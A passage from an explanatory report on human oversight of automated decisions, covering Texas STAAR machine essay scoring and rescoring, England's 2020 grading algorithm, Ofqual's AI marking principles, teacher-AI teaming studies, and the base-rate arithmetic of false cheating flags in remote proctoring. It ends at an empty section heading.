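A ticked box on the checklist confirms that a measure exists, but not that it works. The checklist gives no minimum catch rate. One of its examples is sampling 10% of decision logs. That would mean 180 checks for the fund's small grants and 3,000 for an agency with 30,000 claims, although both need about the same number.

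The Dutch Data Protection Authority's tool has more questions and fewer boxes. The authority published a consultation draft in March 2025 and the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Both versions cover four themes (people, technology and design, process, and governance), and the final version includes override rates among its measures. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the tool does not explain when an output counts as a decision or when a decision significantly affects someone, so organisations still have to answer those legal questions separately.

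Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also expects organisations to test systems already in use. In August 2025, it urgently asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan to test its automated selection tools, with a deadline of 1 December.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, who examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight protect people. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required an agency to test in advance whether people could oversee the algorithm.

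Green's first objection to human oversight is that people mostly cannot do it. They misjudge which outputs are wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The second objection is that a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe, so an agency adopts software it ought to reject. When the software does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than the investigators.

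Green's clearest example of circular reasoning is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

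Green would apply the same logic to overrides. An agency that trusts an algorithm only because staff will often override it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Similarly, the EDPS checklist now says that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not go into production.

Green proposes two stages of approval for high-stakes systems. In the first, the agency explains in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

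- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should play a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

The agency would then have to prove that its planned oversight works. Developers would first run experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the oversight after launch. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would decide whether the system may go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before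 using surveillance technology.

One reply is that the evidence does not support such a general verdict on human ability. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Green also cites a real-world exception in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But thin evidence is also a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it, as Green wants.

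Another reply is that oversight can be useful without being reliable. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, describes it as one of several measures for reducing risk. Under the formula, an officer who catches only 40% of mistakes but overrides just 1% of correct decisions cuts a 5% error rate to 4%. This answers Green's first objection better than the second, because if the fund's rules are unfair, an officer who corrects every departure from them makes the unfair result more consistent.

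Laux, whose proposal the EDPS also summarises, would keep human overseers but design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail or act in their own interest. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, decide in groups and have narrow mandates. People could challenge decisions in court, and organisations would test their oversight and publish the results. Although Laux and Green start from different positions, both would require organisations to justify using the system in the first place.

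A drawback of Green's default is that people keep deciding alone until the agency can prove that a mixed arrangement works, even though nobody may have measured those people's mistakes either. The fairest comparison tests the existing process and the mixed arrangement on the same cases. It is reasonable to require proof in advance for public systems with serious consequences, but for a fund that repays bus fares, a trial on a few hundred old applications would be enough.

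### When to loosen or tighten human involvement

A test result applies to one version of the software, one group of staff and one kind of case. The EDPS recommends reconsidering oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and concluded that more autonomy is not inherently better. They propose that safeguards need to match the authority an organisation gives its AI, because a mismatch brings either risk or needless friction, but they have not yet tested this quantitatively.

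Utah planned to loosen human oversight in stages when it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions originally written by licensed providers. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each category of medicine, followed later by checks of 10%.

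Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

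Completing a set number of cases is a weak reason to remove a safeguard, because a system can reach that number whatever its results. Even if the first 250 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or 240 people among 20,000 patients. Agreement with the AI has the same weakness as an override rate. Assessments by independent doctors who had not seen the AI's answer would provide better evidence.

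Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A plausible reason is that one system gives better warning of its own mistakes.

The hardship fund could write its conditions down before anyone is under pressure to save time:

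| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| At most one error in 240 randomly chosen refusals, and no group of students with a much higher rate | Refusals go out without the officer's approval |
| Two or more errors in a month's 25 checks of refusals | The officer approves every refusal until someone finds the cause |
| A software update or a new application form | The officer approves refusals until a new batch of checks is complete |
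| Several successful appeals from one group of students | That group's applications go to the officer |
| The officer's overrides are wrong more often than right | The university retrains the officer or narrows what they may override |

One error in 240 checks makes an error rate above 2% unlikely, if the checker recognises every error. The second rule reacts on much less evidence. If 1% of refusals are wrong, it would trigger by chance about once every three years. If a fault made 10% wrong, it would trigger within a month 73% of the time. The difference is deliberate, because a missed fault would deprive students of their grants, while a false alarm would take up some hours of the officer's time.

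The last row matters because organisations tend to respond to a scandal by adding another reviewer. If the reviewers' overrides do more harm than good, having them review more cases adds mistakes. In that case, the university should repair or suspend the software and let the officer decide applications without a score in the meantime.

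## Marking exams

Marking a large exam means finding thousands of trained people to read answers to the same few questions within a few weeks. Texas now gives most of this work to software. The state's published figures show how the system divides the work and where students can still lose marks without anyone reading their answers.

In spring 2024, Texas students in grades 3 to 8 took reading tests and older students took two English exams, all part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Each test required two short written answers and an essay. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an automated scoring engine scored all 9,690,388 responses, and 28.2% also went to human scorers.

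The state had redesigned the tests to include far more writing. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine would save $15 million to $20 million a year on human scoring. The Austin Chronicle later put the net saving for 2024 at about $9.8 million. The agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers that year than the roughly 15,000 it had used the year before.

The engine measures features of a response, such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and predicts the score a human marker would give. It is not a chatbot. It was first trained on responses that people had scored in earlier trials of the questions. After the tests closed, the contractors retrained it on some of that spring's responses and rescored everything with the new version.

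### How responses reached a marker

There were three routes to a human marker:

| Route | Which responses | Number | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | About a tenth, picked by chance | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | For example, many words the engine had not met in training, or a high score for a very short essay | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | Those the engine was least likely to have scored as a person would | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

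A response took the low-confidence route to a person if either version of the engine gave it a confidence value in the lowest tenth for that question. The share of responses sent this way is above 10% because the two versions' lowest tenths didn't fully overlap.

Unlike the cost-based threshold described earlier, this threshold depends on the ranking of the responses, so it refers about the same number to human markers whether the engine does well or badly. If next year's essay question suits the engine poorly, many doubtful scores will fall outside the lowest tenth and be issued without a human reading the responses. The random check would reveal the problem.

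### Why the markers worked blind

Markers did not see the engine's score, because the agency wanted the two scores to be independent. If the engine's score had influenced markers, the engine would have looked more accurate than it was. This would also have spoiled the retraining, because the contractors used human scores from the random check to retrain the engine, so it would have been retrained partly on its own output.

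When a person scored a response, that score was final. The engine is built to predict what a human marker would decide, so there is little reason to keep the prediction once a marker has decided. On the low-confidence route, the engine's figures also indicated that its score was unlikely to match a marker's. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says these responses are often on the border between two scores, and sending them to people is meant to make their scores fair and accurate.

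The human scores were also checked. Two people read every referred essay and scored it from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. Their scores were added together, for a maximum of 10. If they differed by more than one point on either scale, an expert scored the essay, and double that score replaced their total. A quarter of the referred short answers had a second reader, and an expert settled any difference.

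### Zeros that nobody read

Some responses received a zero from the software and never reached a person:

- blank responses;
- refusals such as "I don't know", and responses with no letters or numbers;
- responses of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish;
- responses with too few words, which for an essay meant eight or fewer;
- responses made up mainly of the same text repeated;
- essays in which 80% of the text exactly matched the reading passage, the question or the directions.

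These rules decided about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000. Among third graders, the share was nearly 16%.

Most of these zeros are probably right, because a marker can find little to reward in eight words. The copying rule is riskier. Human markers' code for copied work covered a response that "lacks any original writing", but an essay that is four-fifths copied may still contain several of the student's own sentences. The random check could not catch such a mistake, because the software set these essays aside before the sample was drawn. The agency could test the rule cheaply by having experts read 300 of these zeros, chosen at random.

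In a public document from 2023, the agency said that responses with "condition codes", the engine's labels for blank, copied or otherwise odd responses, go to trained human scorers. But in spring 2024, only responses with three of the nine codes did.

One of those three codes was for responses with unfamiliar vocabulary, and experts gave nearly all of them zero. The 2024 report therefore suggests that people might stop reading these responses. But about 3% of the third-grade essays with this code, from some 55 children, earned at least one point for ideas. Another code was for essays whose engine scores looked odd. Experts gave 92% of these third-grade essays at least one point for ideas, so people clearly needed to read them.

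### How often the engine and the markers agreed

Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, compared the engine's scores with those of the markers. The percentages below show how often two scores were identical, averaged across questions. They exclude responses with condition codes.

| | Random check: two people | Random check: engine and person | Low confidence: two people | Low confidence: engine and person |
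|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (up to 1 or 2 points) | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Essay, ideas (up to 6 points) | – | 53.8% | – | 38.4% |
| Essay, conventions (up to 4 points) | – | 57.9% | – | 38.0% |

The essay rows have no figure for two people because each score on these scales comes from two readers. Two readers in the random check gave the same score 64% of the time on the 0-to-3 scale that each reader used for ideas. The engine's component models matched a single reader slightly more often.

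Software trained to imitate markers can agree with them more than they agree with each other. One reason is that the engine learned from many markers, so it predicts something close to a typical score, and fatigue doesn't affect its scoring. Another is that, for short answers, the engine was compared with the final human score, which an expert had sometimes corrected, while the figure for two people compares their first readings. High agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that markers commonly make, because the engine will have learned those too.

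On the low-confidence route, people agreed less with each other and the engine's agreement with them fell further, so the route was finding responses that were hard for everyone and hardest for the engine. But its value varied widely between questions. On one ninth-grade reading question, two people agreed on 77.8% of the low-confidence responses, while the engine and a person agreed on only 63.9%. On another ninth-grade question, which asked students to rewrite sentences, the engine matched the final human score 95.1% of the time and two people matched each other 94.6% of the time. The state had people score 75,321 low-confidence responses to the second question with no visible gain in agreement. Setting the threshold separately for each question would have let scorers spend that time on harder ones.

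In NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*, school superintendents reported more zeros on the written questions after the new system began. The agency blamed a new scoring guide, under which a zero for ideas also meant a zero for conventions. In the random check, where people and the engine scored the same essays, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in every grade. In grade 5, for instance, people gave zero to 47% of the essays and the engine to 38%. The comparison supports the agency on the engine's ordinary scoring, but it leaves out the automatic zeros.

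Cambium also checked agreement for boys and girls, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and those still learning English. The engine met the agency's targets for every group on every question except one, a tenth-grade reading question on which it missed the target for boys and English learners.

### Requests for rescoring

If a student's response took none of the three routes to a human scorer, a parent or school district can still ask for a rescore, which a person always does. A rescore can raise the score but not lower it, and the agency charges $50 if the score does not change.

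Texas schools' requests to rescore STAAR reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. The 2024 figure may use a different unit from the districts' own counts, because Dallas alone reported asking for reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to districts learning that they could ask.

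The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas ISD submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and that 35% received higher scores. Statewide, 28% of the tests submitted by late July received higher scores. In 2026, more than 13,300 rescoring requests, or about 21%, led to higher scores.

The changes affected both students and schools. One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests, and 22 scores went up, moving seven students from failing to passing. Some of the seven no longer had to take a remedial class. Texas also grades its schools from A to F, largely on STAAR results. The Arlington district had made 4,370 requests, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In December 2025, the scores of 38 of its schools rose, and some schools gained a whole letter grade.

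Access to this remedy is uneven. At $50 for each unchanged score, Dallas would have owed about $176,000 in 2025. A large district can reasonably take that risk, but the high school's principal doubted that many parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own. Results also arrive weeks after the school year ends, when timetables for the next year may already depend on them.

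### Why the rescores do not give an error rate

Districts request second readings for the tests whose scores are most likely to rise, so the Dallas figures don't show that 35% of all STAAR scores are too low. Suppose a second reading of a district's 10,000 tests would raise 500 scores and lower another 500. If teachers pick out 1,000 students whose scores look surprisingly low, and 350 of those scores would rise, then 35% of the district's requests succeed, although only 5% of all its scores would have gone up.

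The statewide figures fit this explanation. As requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, the share that succeeded fell from 28% to about 21%, as one would expect if districts had sent their strongest cases first. The engine or the tests may also have changed between the two years.

The agency emphasises that only a small share of all tests had their scores raised. In 2025 it was roughly 6,200 out of more than 3 million, or 0.2%. This percentage is no better as an error rate, because nobody reread the tests that were not submitted for review. Since a review cannot lower a score, neither figure includes students who received too many points.

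A changed score does not prove that the first one was wrong. In the 2024 random check, two human readers of the same essay gave different scores for ideas 36% of the time. If the second reader's score was higher in half of those cases, a fresh reader would have given a higher score to about 18% of essays even with no engine involved. Alpine, a small district in West Texas, submitted 79 tests for rescoring, and 37% of them went up. The agency told the district in a letter that rescoring had changed scores first given by people as well as by the engine, and that judging writing is inherently variable.

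Menchaca's figures for 2026 support the agency on this point. People had set 42% of the scores that later rose, although they review only about a quarter of responses. This does not show that the markers are worse than the engine, because the low-confidence route gives them the hardest responses.

A group of districts had sued the state over the tests, citing the success rate of rescores as part of their argument, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". His reasoning is sound, but it also limits what the state's own evidence can show, because Texas judges its engine almost entirely by agreement with people.

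The third-grade results are harder to explain by ordinary differences between readers. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests in 2025. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% of the students gained four or more points on the ten-point essay scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of submitted third-grade tests. Choosing promising cases can produce a high success rate, but jumps of four points suggest that something went wrong in scoring at least some of these essays. One possible cause is the automatic zeros, which had been most common in third grade the year before.

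In a fair test, experts would rescore a random sample of responses, some scored by the engine and some by people, without knowing which were which. They would record which scores should fall as well as which should rise, even if the state then lowered nobody's score. Texas already checks a random sample, but it has no expert review in which the first human score can also be found wrong.

The agency has told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response if the engine stops matching human scores closely enough. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, worries that these checks will lapse over time. He points out that small differences can decide whether a student passes or a school keeps its rating, though he does not regard the rescores as decisive evidence against the engine. The agency also argues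 that scoring everything by hand would delay results.

### The short typed answers of 2026

In September 2026, Texas raised the scores of about 27,200 students after a review that was separate from the rescoring requests. The Texas Tribune reports that the review covered "text entry" questions, where a student types a number, a word or a phrase. The scoring engine had not scored any of these answers, so the corrections are not evidence about the engine.

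The original rules for what counted as correct were at fault. The agency's spokesperson said, for example, that if the answer to a question was "first", experts might decide to give credit to a student who typed "ferst". Experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on 1.7% of them. Five districts and nine schools received better ratings.

Unlike the system of requests, this review reached every student who had given such an answer, including those whose parents would never have paid for a rescore. It also corrected the rule, so everyone who wrote "ferst" received the same credit. Rescoring by request can leave two students with identical answers and different scores because only one of them asked.

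### England's grades in 2020

In summer 2020, England awarded grades without exams, which the government had cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each subject, schools submitted the grade they expected each student would have achieved and ranked their students. A statistical model from Ofqual, the exams regulator, calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in earlier years and its current students' results in previous exams. Students received these grades in rank order. Where a school had only a few students in a subject, the model gave weight to the teachers' grades, but for larger groups it used their rankings and not their grades.

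Suppose 30 students were due to take the chemistry exam at a school where nobody had earned the top grade in recent years. Unless this group had clearly stronger earlier results than previous groups, the model would not have assigned any of them the top grade, however good their work was.

No one reviewed individual students' grades before their release. When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than those the schools had submitted. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual let students have their school's grade wherever it was higher.

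Teachers contributed to every one of these grades. They were a gate by the causal test, because the model could not place a student whom nobody had ranked. But they supplied only an input and could not stop a result they could see was absurd. About 3.5% of results were two or more grades below the school's assessment. Having a person review those before release would have been far less work than reviewing every result, though it would not have fixed the model's basic unfairness to strong students at schools with weak records.

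### Why Ofqual bars AI as the sole marker

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper by Joanna Williamson, restates this position and examines the reasons for it. The Texas system would not comply with this rule, because its engine alone decides most scores. The EU's AI Act is less strict. It treats exam marking as a high-risk use of AI but allows it with safeguards.

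Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and Williamson argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, even when its marks closely match an examiner's. The regulator is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. A student who challenges a mark needs to know what it was based on, but even experts struggle to explain how a large neural network reached its output. Some generative models can also give the same answer a different mark on a second run, so the result of an appeal could depend partly on chance.

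Exams in England also pose practical difficulties. Texas tests its questions in advance and trains its engine on the results. Exam boards in England write new papers for each session and almost never test the questions first, so they have no marked answers to train an engine on before the exam. Most students also write by hand, and software that converts handwriting to text may silently correct spelling mistakes that the marker should penalise.

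Public trust matters too, because a qualification has value only if employers and universities believe in it. Williamson cites Newton's argument that people tolerate random marking errors better than systematic ones, since random errors favour nobody. An engine that consistently undervalues one kind of essay could therefore damage confidence more than a group of markers who make more mistakes in total.

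Some of these reasons may weaken, because newer models can mark a question they have never seen by following the mark scheme, and their abilities are changing quickly. But the need for an accountable person does not depend on how capable the software is. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, but wants evidence for each qualification, because good results in one subject do not show that an engine can mark another. Agreement with human marks would not be enough evidence on its own.

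The paper also raises an objection to dividing answers between software and people, as Texas does. Unless a question has one objectively right answer, software and people in practice mark on slightly different criteria. In Texas, for example, the engine's scores in the random check averaged 0.91 on a third-grade reading question worth two points, while people's scores for the same answers averaged 0.81. A child whose answer went to a person was at a small disadvantage unrelated to the answer.

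### Letting software check the marker

Ofqual supports exploring AI for quality checks. In England, a second person is unlikely to look at a script unless the exam board selects it for checking or someone queries the result. Machine scoring could provide some check on every script without deciding any marks.

Williamson takes one version of this design from a 2012 framework by Xi, Breyer and a different Williamson. A person marks the answer and an engine scores it separately. The person's mark stands unless the two scores differ by more than a set limit, in which case a second person marks the answer. This reverses the roles in supervised automation, because the human mark takes effect by default and the software checks it.

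Suppose an exam board has 1,000 essays and the first marker is badly wrong about 50 of them. The engine's score is far from the marker's on 40 of those 50, and on 60 essays that the marker judged well. A second marker who reads these 100 essays could correct 40 serious mistakes. If the board instead picked 100 essays at random, it would expect to find only five. The board should still have some essays reread at random, to look for mistakes like the other ten, which the engine shares with the first marker.

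The design also limits the harm when an engine misjudges originality. A former Texas scorer told The Austin Chronicle that a machine might give students who write in an unusual style lower scores than they deserve. Under this design, if the marker rates an inventive essay highly and the engine rates it poorly, the essay goes to another person. The student may wait longer for the result but does not lose marks because of the software.

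Williamson lists two other ways of using both scores. A board could average or add them, or treat the human mark as one more piece of evidence in a formula. Both methods give the engine a direct influence on every mark, so they need stronger evidence that its scores are valid. Automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE and TOEFL, two tests that many universities use for admissions.

The board can also use the gaps to decide which markers need more training. If one marker's scores differ widely from the engine's on 25% of scripts and colleagues' scores do so on 8%, the board could give that marker another round of standardisation, in which markers practise applying the mark scheme consistently. A senior examiner should read some of the scripts first, because the marker may have been given scripts from a school whose students write in a way the engine scores inaccurately. For the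 same reason, Williamson wants boards to monitor whether the gaps affect some groups of students more than others.

When markers are checked in this way, people still read every essay once, and the second readings add to the cost. A board would adopt the check to improve its marking, whereas Texas adopted its engine to avoid hiring more people. The extra cost depends on the limit the board sets on the gap between scores. If the limit is one mark, second markers may have to read a third of the essays, including many whose scores differ no more than those of two careful people would. With a limit of four marks, they will read few essays, but moderate errors will go uncorrected. To set the limit, the board can have experts re-mark a sample of essays at each size of gap and find where a second reading starts to improve the result. The second marker should see neither of the earlier scores.

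## Classroom teaching and remote exam supervision

Marking software deals with work students have already finished. Schools and universities also use software to choose exercises and give feedback during lessons, and to look for signs of cheating during exams that students take at home. The teacher's role differs greatly between these uses.

### Six levels of automation in teaching

In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar adapts the car industry's six levels of driving automation to software that adjusts teaching to each student. Molenaar divides the work into detecting what a student does, diagnosing what the student knows and acting on the diagnosis. The table shows these steps at each level.

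| Level | Who detects | Who diagnoses | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher | Lesson with paper exercises |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher and software | Teacher | Teacher | Dashboard of students' progress |
| 2. Partial automation | Teacher and software | Teacher and software | Software does a few set tasks, teacher the rest | Snappet |
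| 3. Conditional automation | Mostly software | Mostly software | Software, which alerts the teacher when it needs help | MATHia |
| 4. High automation | Software | Software | Software, within one subject | MathSpring |
| 5. Full automation | Software | Software | Software, in every subject | None yet; Alelo's language software is a possible first step |

Snappet, which 45% of Dutch primary schools were using, records a child's answers, estimates what the child knows and picks the next problem to match. MATHia, an American maths program for grades 6 to 12, also comments on each step of a solution and decides when a student has mastered a topic.

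Molenaar places the change of control between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the teacher runs the lesson and delegates a few tasks. At level 3, the software runs most of the practice while the teacher monitors it and steps in when a student stops progressing. By the causal test, the change comes earlier for some tasks. Snappet picks the next problem even if the teacher does nothing, so even at level 2 the teacher can only switch that feature on or off. At level 4, teachers generally don't need to monitor the software, so they no longer supervise it in any useful sense.

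The levels are hard to apply to real products. Molenaar classes Snappet as partial automation, but Snappet adjusts feedback, problems and the order of topics together, which Molenaar says moves software towards level 3. A school should therefore ask for the software's level and also list what it does by itself.

Molenaar considers acting the hardest of the three steps, because there is little evidence about which response helps which student. Teachers seem similarly cautious. Those in *LearnLens* (2025) trusted a dashboard's AI summaries of students' answers but were sceptical of its suggestions for changing their lessons.

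### Whether the teacher gains or loses skill

Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that Molenaar's model only divides tasks between teachers and software and doesn't explain how working with AI changes a teacher's competence. They propose five levels of "teaming" and review 103 studies of AI tools for teachers to see which levels occur. The last column covers the roughly 40 studies that involved generative AI, some of which count at more than one level.

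| Level | What the teacher and the AI do | What the teacher may learn | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Teacher makes a request, AI carries it out | Little beyond how to use the tool | 14% |
| Situational | AI reports on the class, teacher decides what to do | To notice more about the class | 23% |
| Operational | Teacher sets goals or rules, AI works towards them | To turn teaching judgement into clear rules | 67% |
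| Praxical | AI makes suggestions, teacher corrects them, AI adapts | To reflect on their own habits | 2% |
| Synergistic | Each challenges the other's reasoning | Skills that neither had alone | None |

The two models can describe the same job differently. A teacher who approves AI-written feedback before students see it is a gate. In slides about the framework, Cukurova calls this person a "delivery gatekeeper" at the transactional level, where competence hardly grows. If the software learns from the teacher's corrections and the teacher thinks about why they keep making them, the teacher is still a gate, but the teaming is praxical.

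*A conceptual framework for teacher-AI teaming in education* (2026) stresses that the levels are not a ranking. For example, a teacher who needs a worksheet translated has no need to discuss it with the software. The greater concern is replacement, in which the AI does a task with no further involvement from the teacher, who may then lose the skill.

However, there is little evidence yet on whether any level of oversight builds or erodes competence. In one study classed as praxical under the framework, AI help cut grading time by 44% and raised accuracy by 6%, but nobody measured the graders' competence before and after. A trial with 259 teachers in England found that generative AI cut weekly planning time from 81.5 to 56.2 minutes without lowering the quality of lesson plans, but it did not show whether the teachers could still plan as well without AI. A school could find out by asking teachers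 to write feedback on the same kinds of answers, without AI, at the start and end of a year.

### How teachers handle AI drafts

In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on students' short answers. The study's 117 teachers first labelled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. The AI then drafted a comment, which the teacher could accept, edit or rewrite before the student saw it.

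Teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the most active tenth edited about two thirds or more. Fifty-seven teachers never edited a draft, but this does not prove that they were approving drafts without checking them. Teachers saw only 11.5 drafts each on average, and the number varied widely. A teacher with a 22% chance of editing any one draft would leave three in a row unchanged 47% of the time.

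When teachers did edit, they cut the average comment from 48 words to 41. A few edits changed the judgement. One teacher replaced the AI's congratulations with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete, and another added a warning about plagiarism. Borchers and colleagues did not check whether the accepted drafts contained mistakes, so their study does not measure how often teachers caught them.

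In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi also measured what students learned. Their trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others an AI drafted them and one of 17 tutors checked each draft before sending it.

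The tutors sent 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Another 19.5% changed the tone. The table shows how often students then answered correctly.

| Help the student received | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
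| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The trial had no group that received the AI's messages unchecked, so it did not measure how much the tutors' checking added. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful, but it covered only the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, not the 2,691 they had approved. Three of the five tutors interviewed said that the AI's drafts had taught them new ways to question or explain, which is some evidence that people can become more skilled by checking an AI's work.

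Reviewing material that many students will use, such as an AI-written marking guide, lets a teacher improve feedback for a whole class in the time it may take to correct individual comments for only a few students. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), which covered 33 classrooms, over 60% of teachers said they could use AI-written marking guides, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major ones.

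### Supervising a whole class

Staff cannot always check every message an AI sends. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a programming class in which an AI assistant answered 54 graduate students directly while an instructor and two teaching assistants watched a dashboard. The AI sent 1,107 messages during a 50-minute exercise. If approving each message took 15 seconds, the three staff, splitting the work, would have needed about an hour and a half.

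The staff controlled the kind of help the AI gave. They could set it to ask guiding questions, give direct technical answers, choose between the two or stay silent. Everyone started with guiding questions. When ten minutes passed without anyone finishing a task, the staff let the AI choose. The staff dealt with 12 of the dashboard's 15 alerts, which flagged events such as a student rejecting the AI's help three times or finishing suspiciously fast. They also read the records of 46 students, changed the AI's setting for 22 and helped five in person.

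This is a promising form of supervised automation because one decision by the staff changed many later messages. But the study covered a single session with no comparison group, and few schools have three staff for 54 students.

Over a longer period, supervisors may overlook some students. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) studied 339 students in 14 classes that used MATHia in 2022–23. The MATHia dashboard showed each student's progress and let teachers record whom they had helped. Teachers recorded help in 364 of 9,565 student sessions (3.8%), counting each student in each lesson as one session.

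Students a teacher had helped before received help in 6.8% of sessions, compared with 2.6% for the others. The pattern remained after Jin and colleagues allowed for factors such as idleness and class size. Students who had been idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. These findings conflict with separate interviews in which nine teachers said they tried to share their attention fairly and treated idleness as a priority.

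Some students may have needed more help, and teachers probably did not record every visit. Help was also correlated with learning in the same session but did not predict new skills in the next one. Still, an alert about who is struggling now cannot show which students a teacher has not visited for three weeks, so a dashboard should show both.

### Why most cheating flags can be false

Remote exam software records a student's webcam, microphone and screen. It flags events such as a second face, a voice or a long look away from the screen, and a person then has to decide whether the student cheated. In principle this is task sharing, because a flag alone does not count as an accusation of cheating.

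Suppose 2,000 students take an exam at home and 1% of them cheat. The software flags 90% of the students who cheat and only 5% of those who don't:

- Of the 20 students who cheat, it flags 18.
- Of the 1,980 honest students, it flags 99.

The software is right about 95% of all the students, yet 99 of its 117 flags, or 85%, are false. Honest students are so much more numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the cheating. The share of false flags falls when cheating is more common:

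| Students who cheat | Cheating students flagged | Honest students flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 85% |
| 5% | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 20% | 360 | 80 | 18% |

Even a better detector, one that flagged only 1% of honest students, would produce about 20 false flags and 18 correct ones if 1% of students cheated.

The risk also grows over a degree. If an honest student has a 5% chance of a false flag in each exam, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one in eight exams is 34%. The flags often won't be independent, because a student who looks away while thinking, or who shares a noisy flat, may get one every time. A reviewer could mistake these repeated flags for growing evidence of cheating.

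Human review therefore has to be very accurate. Suppose a reviewer clears 90% of the honest students and confirms 80% of those who cheated. About 10 honest students and 14 who cheated would still be accused, so four in ten accusations would be false. A recording of someone looking down may not contain enough information for a reviewer to do better.

### How often people checked the flags

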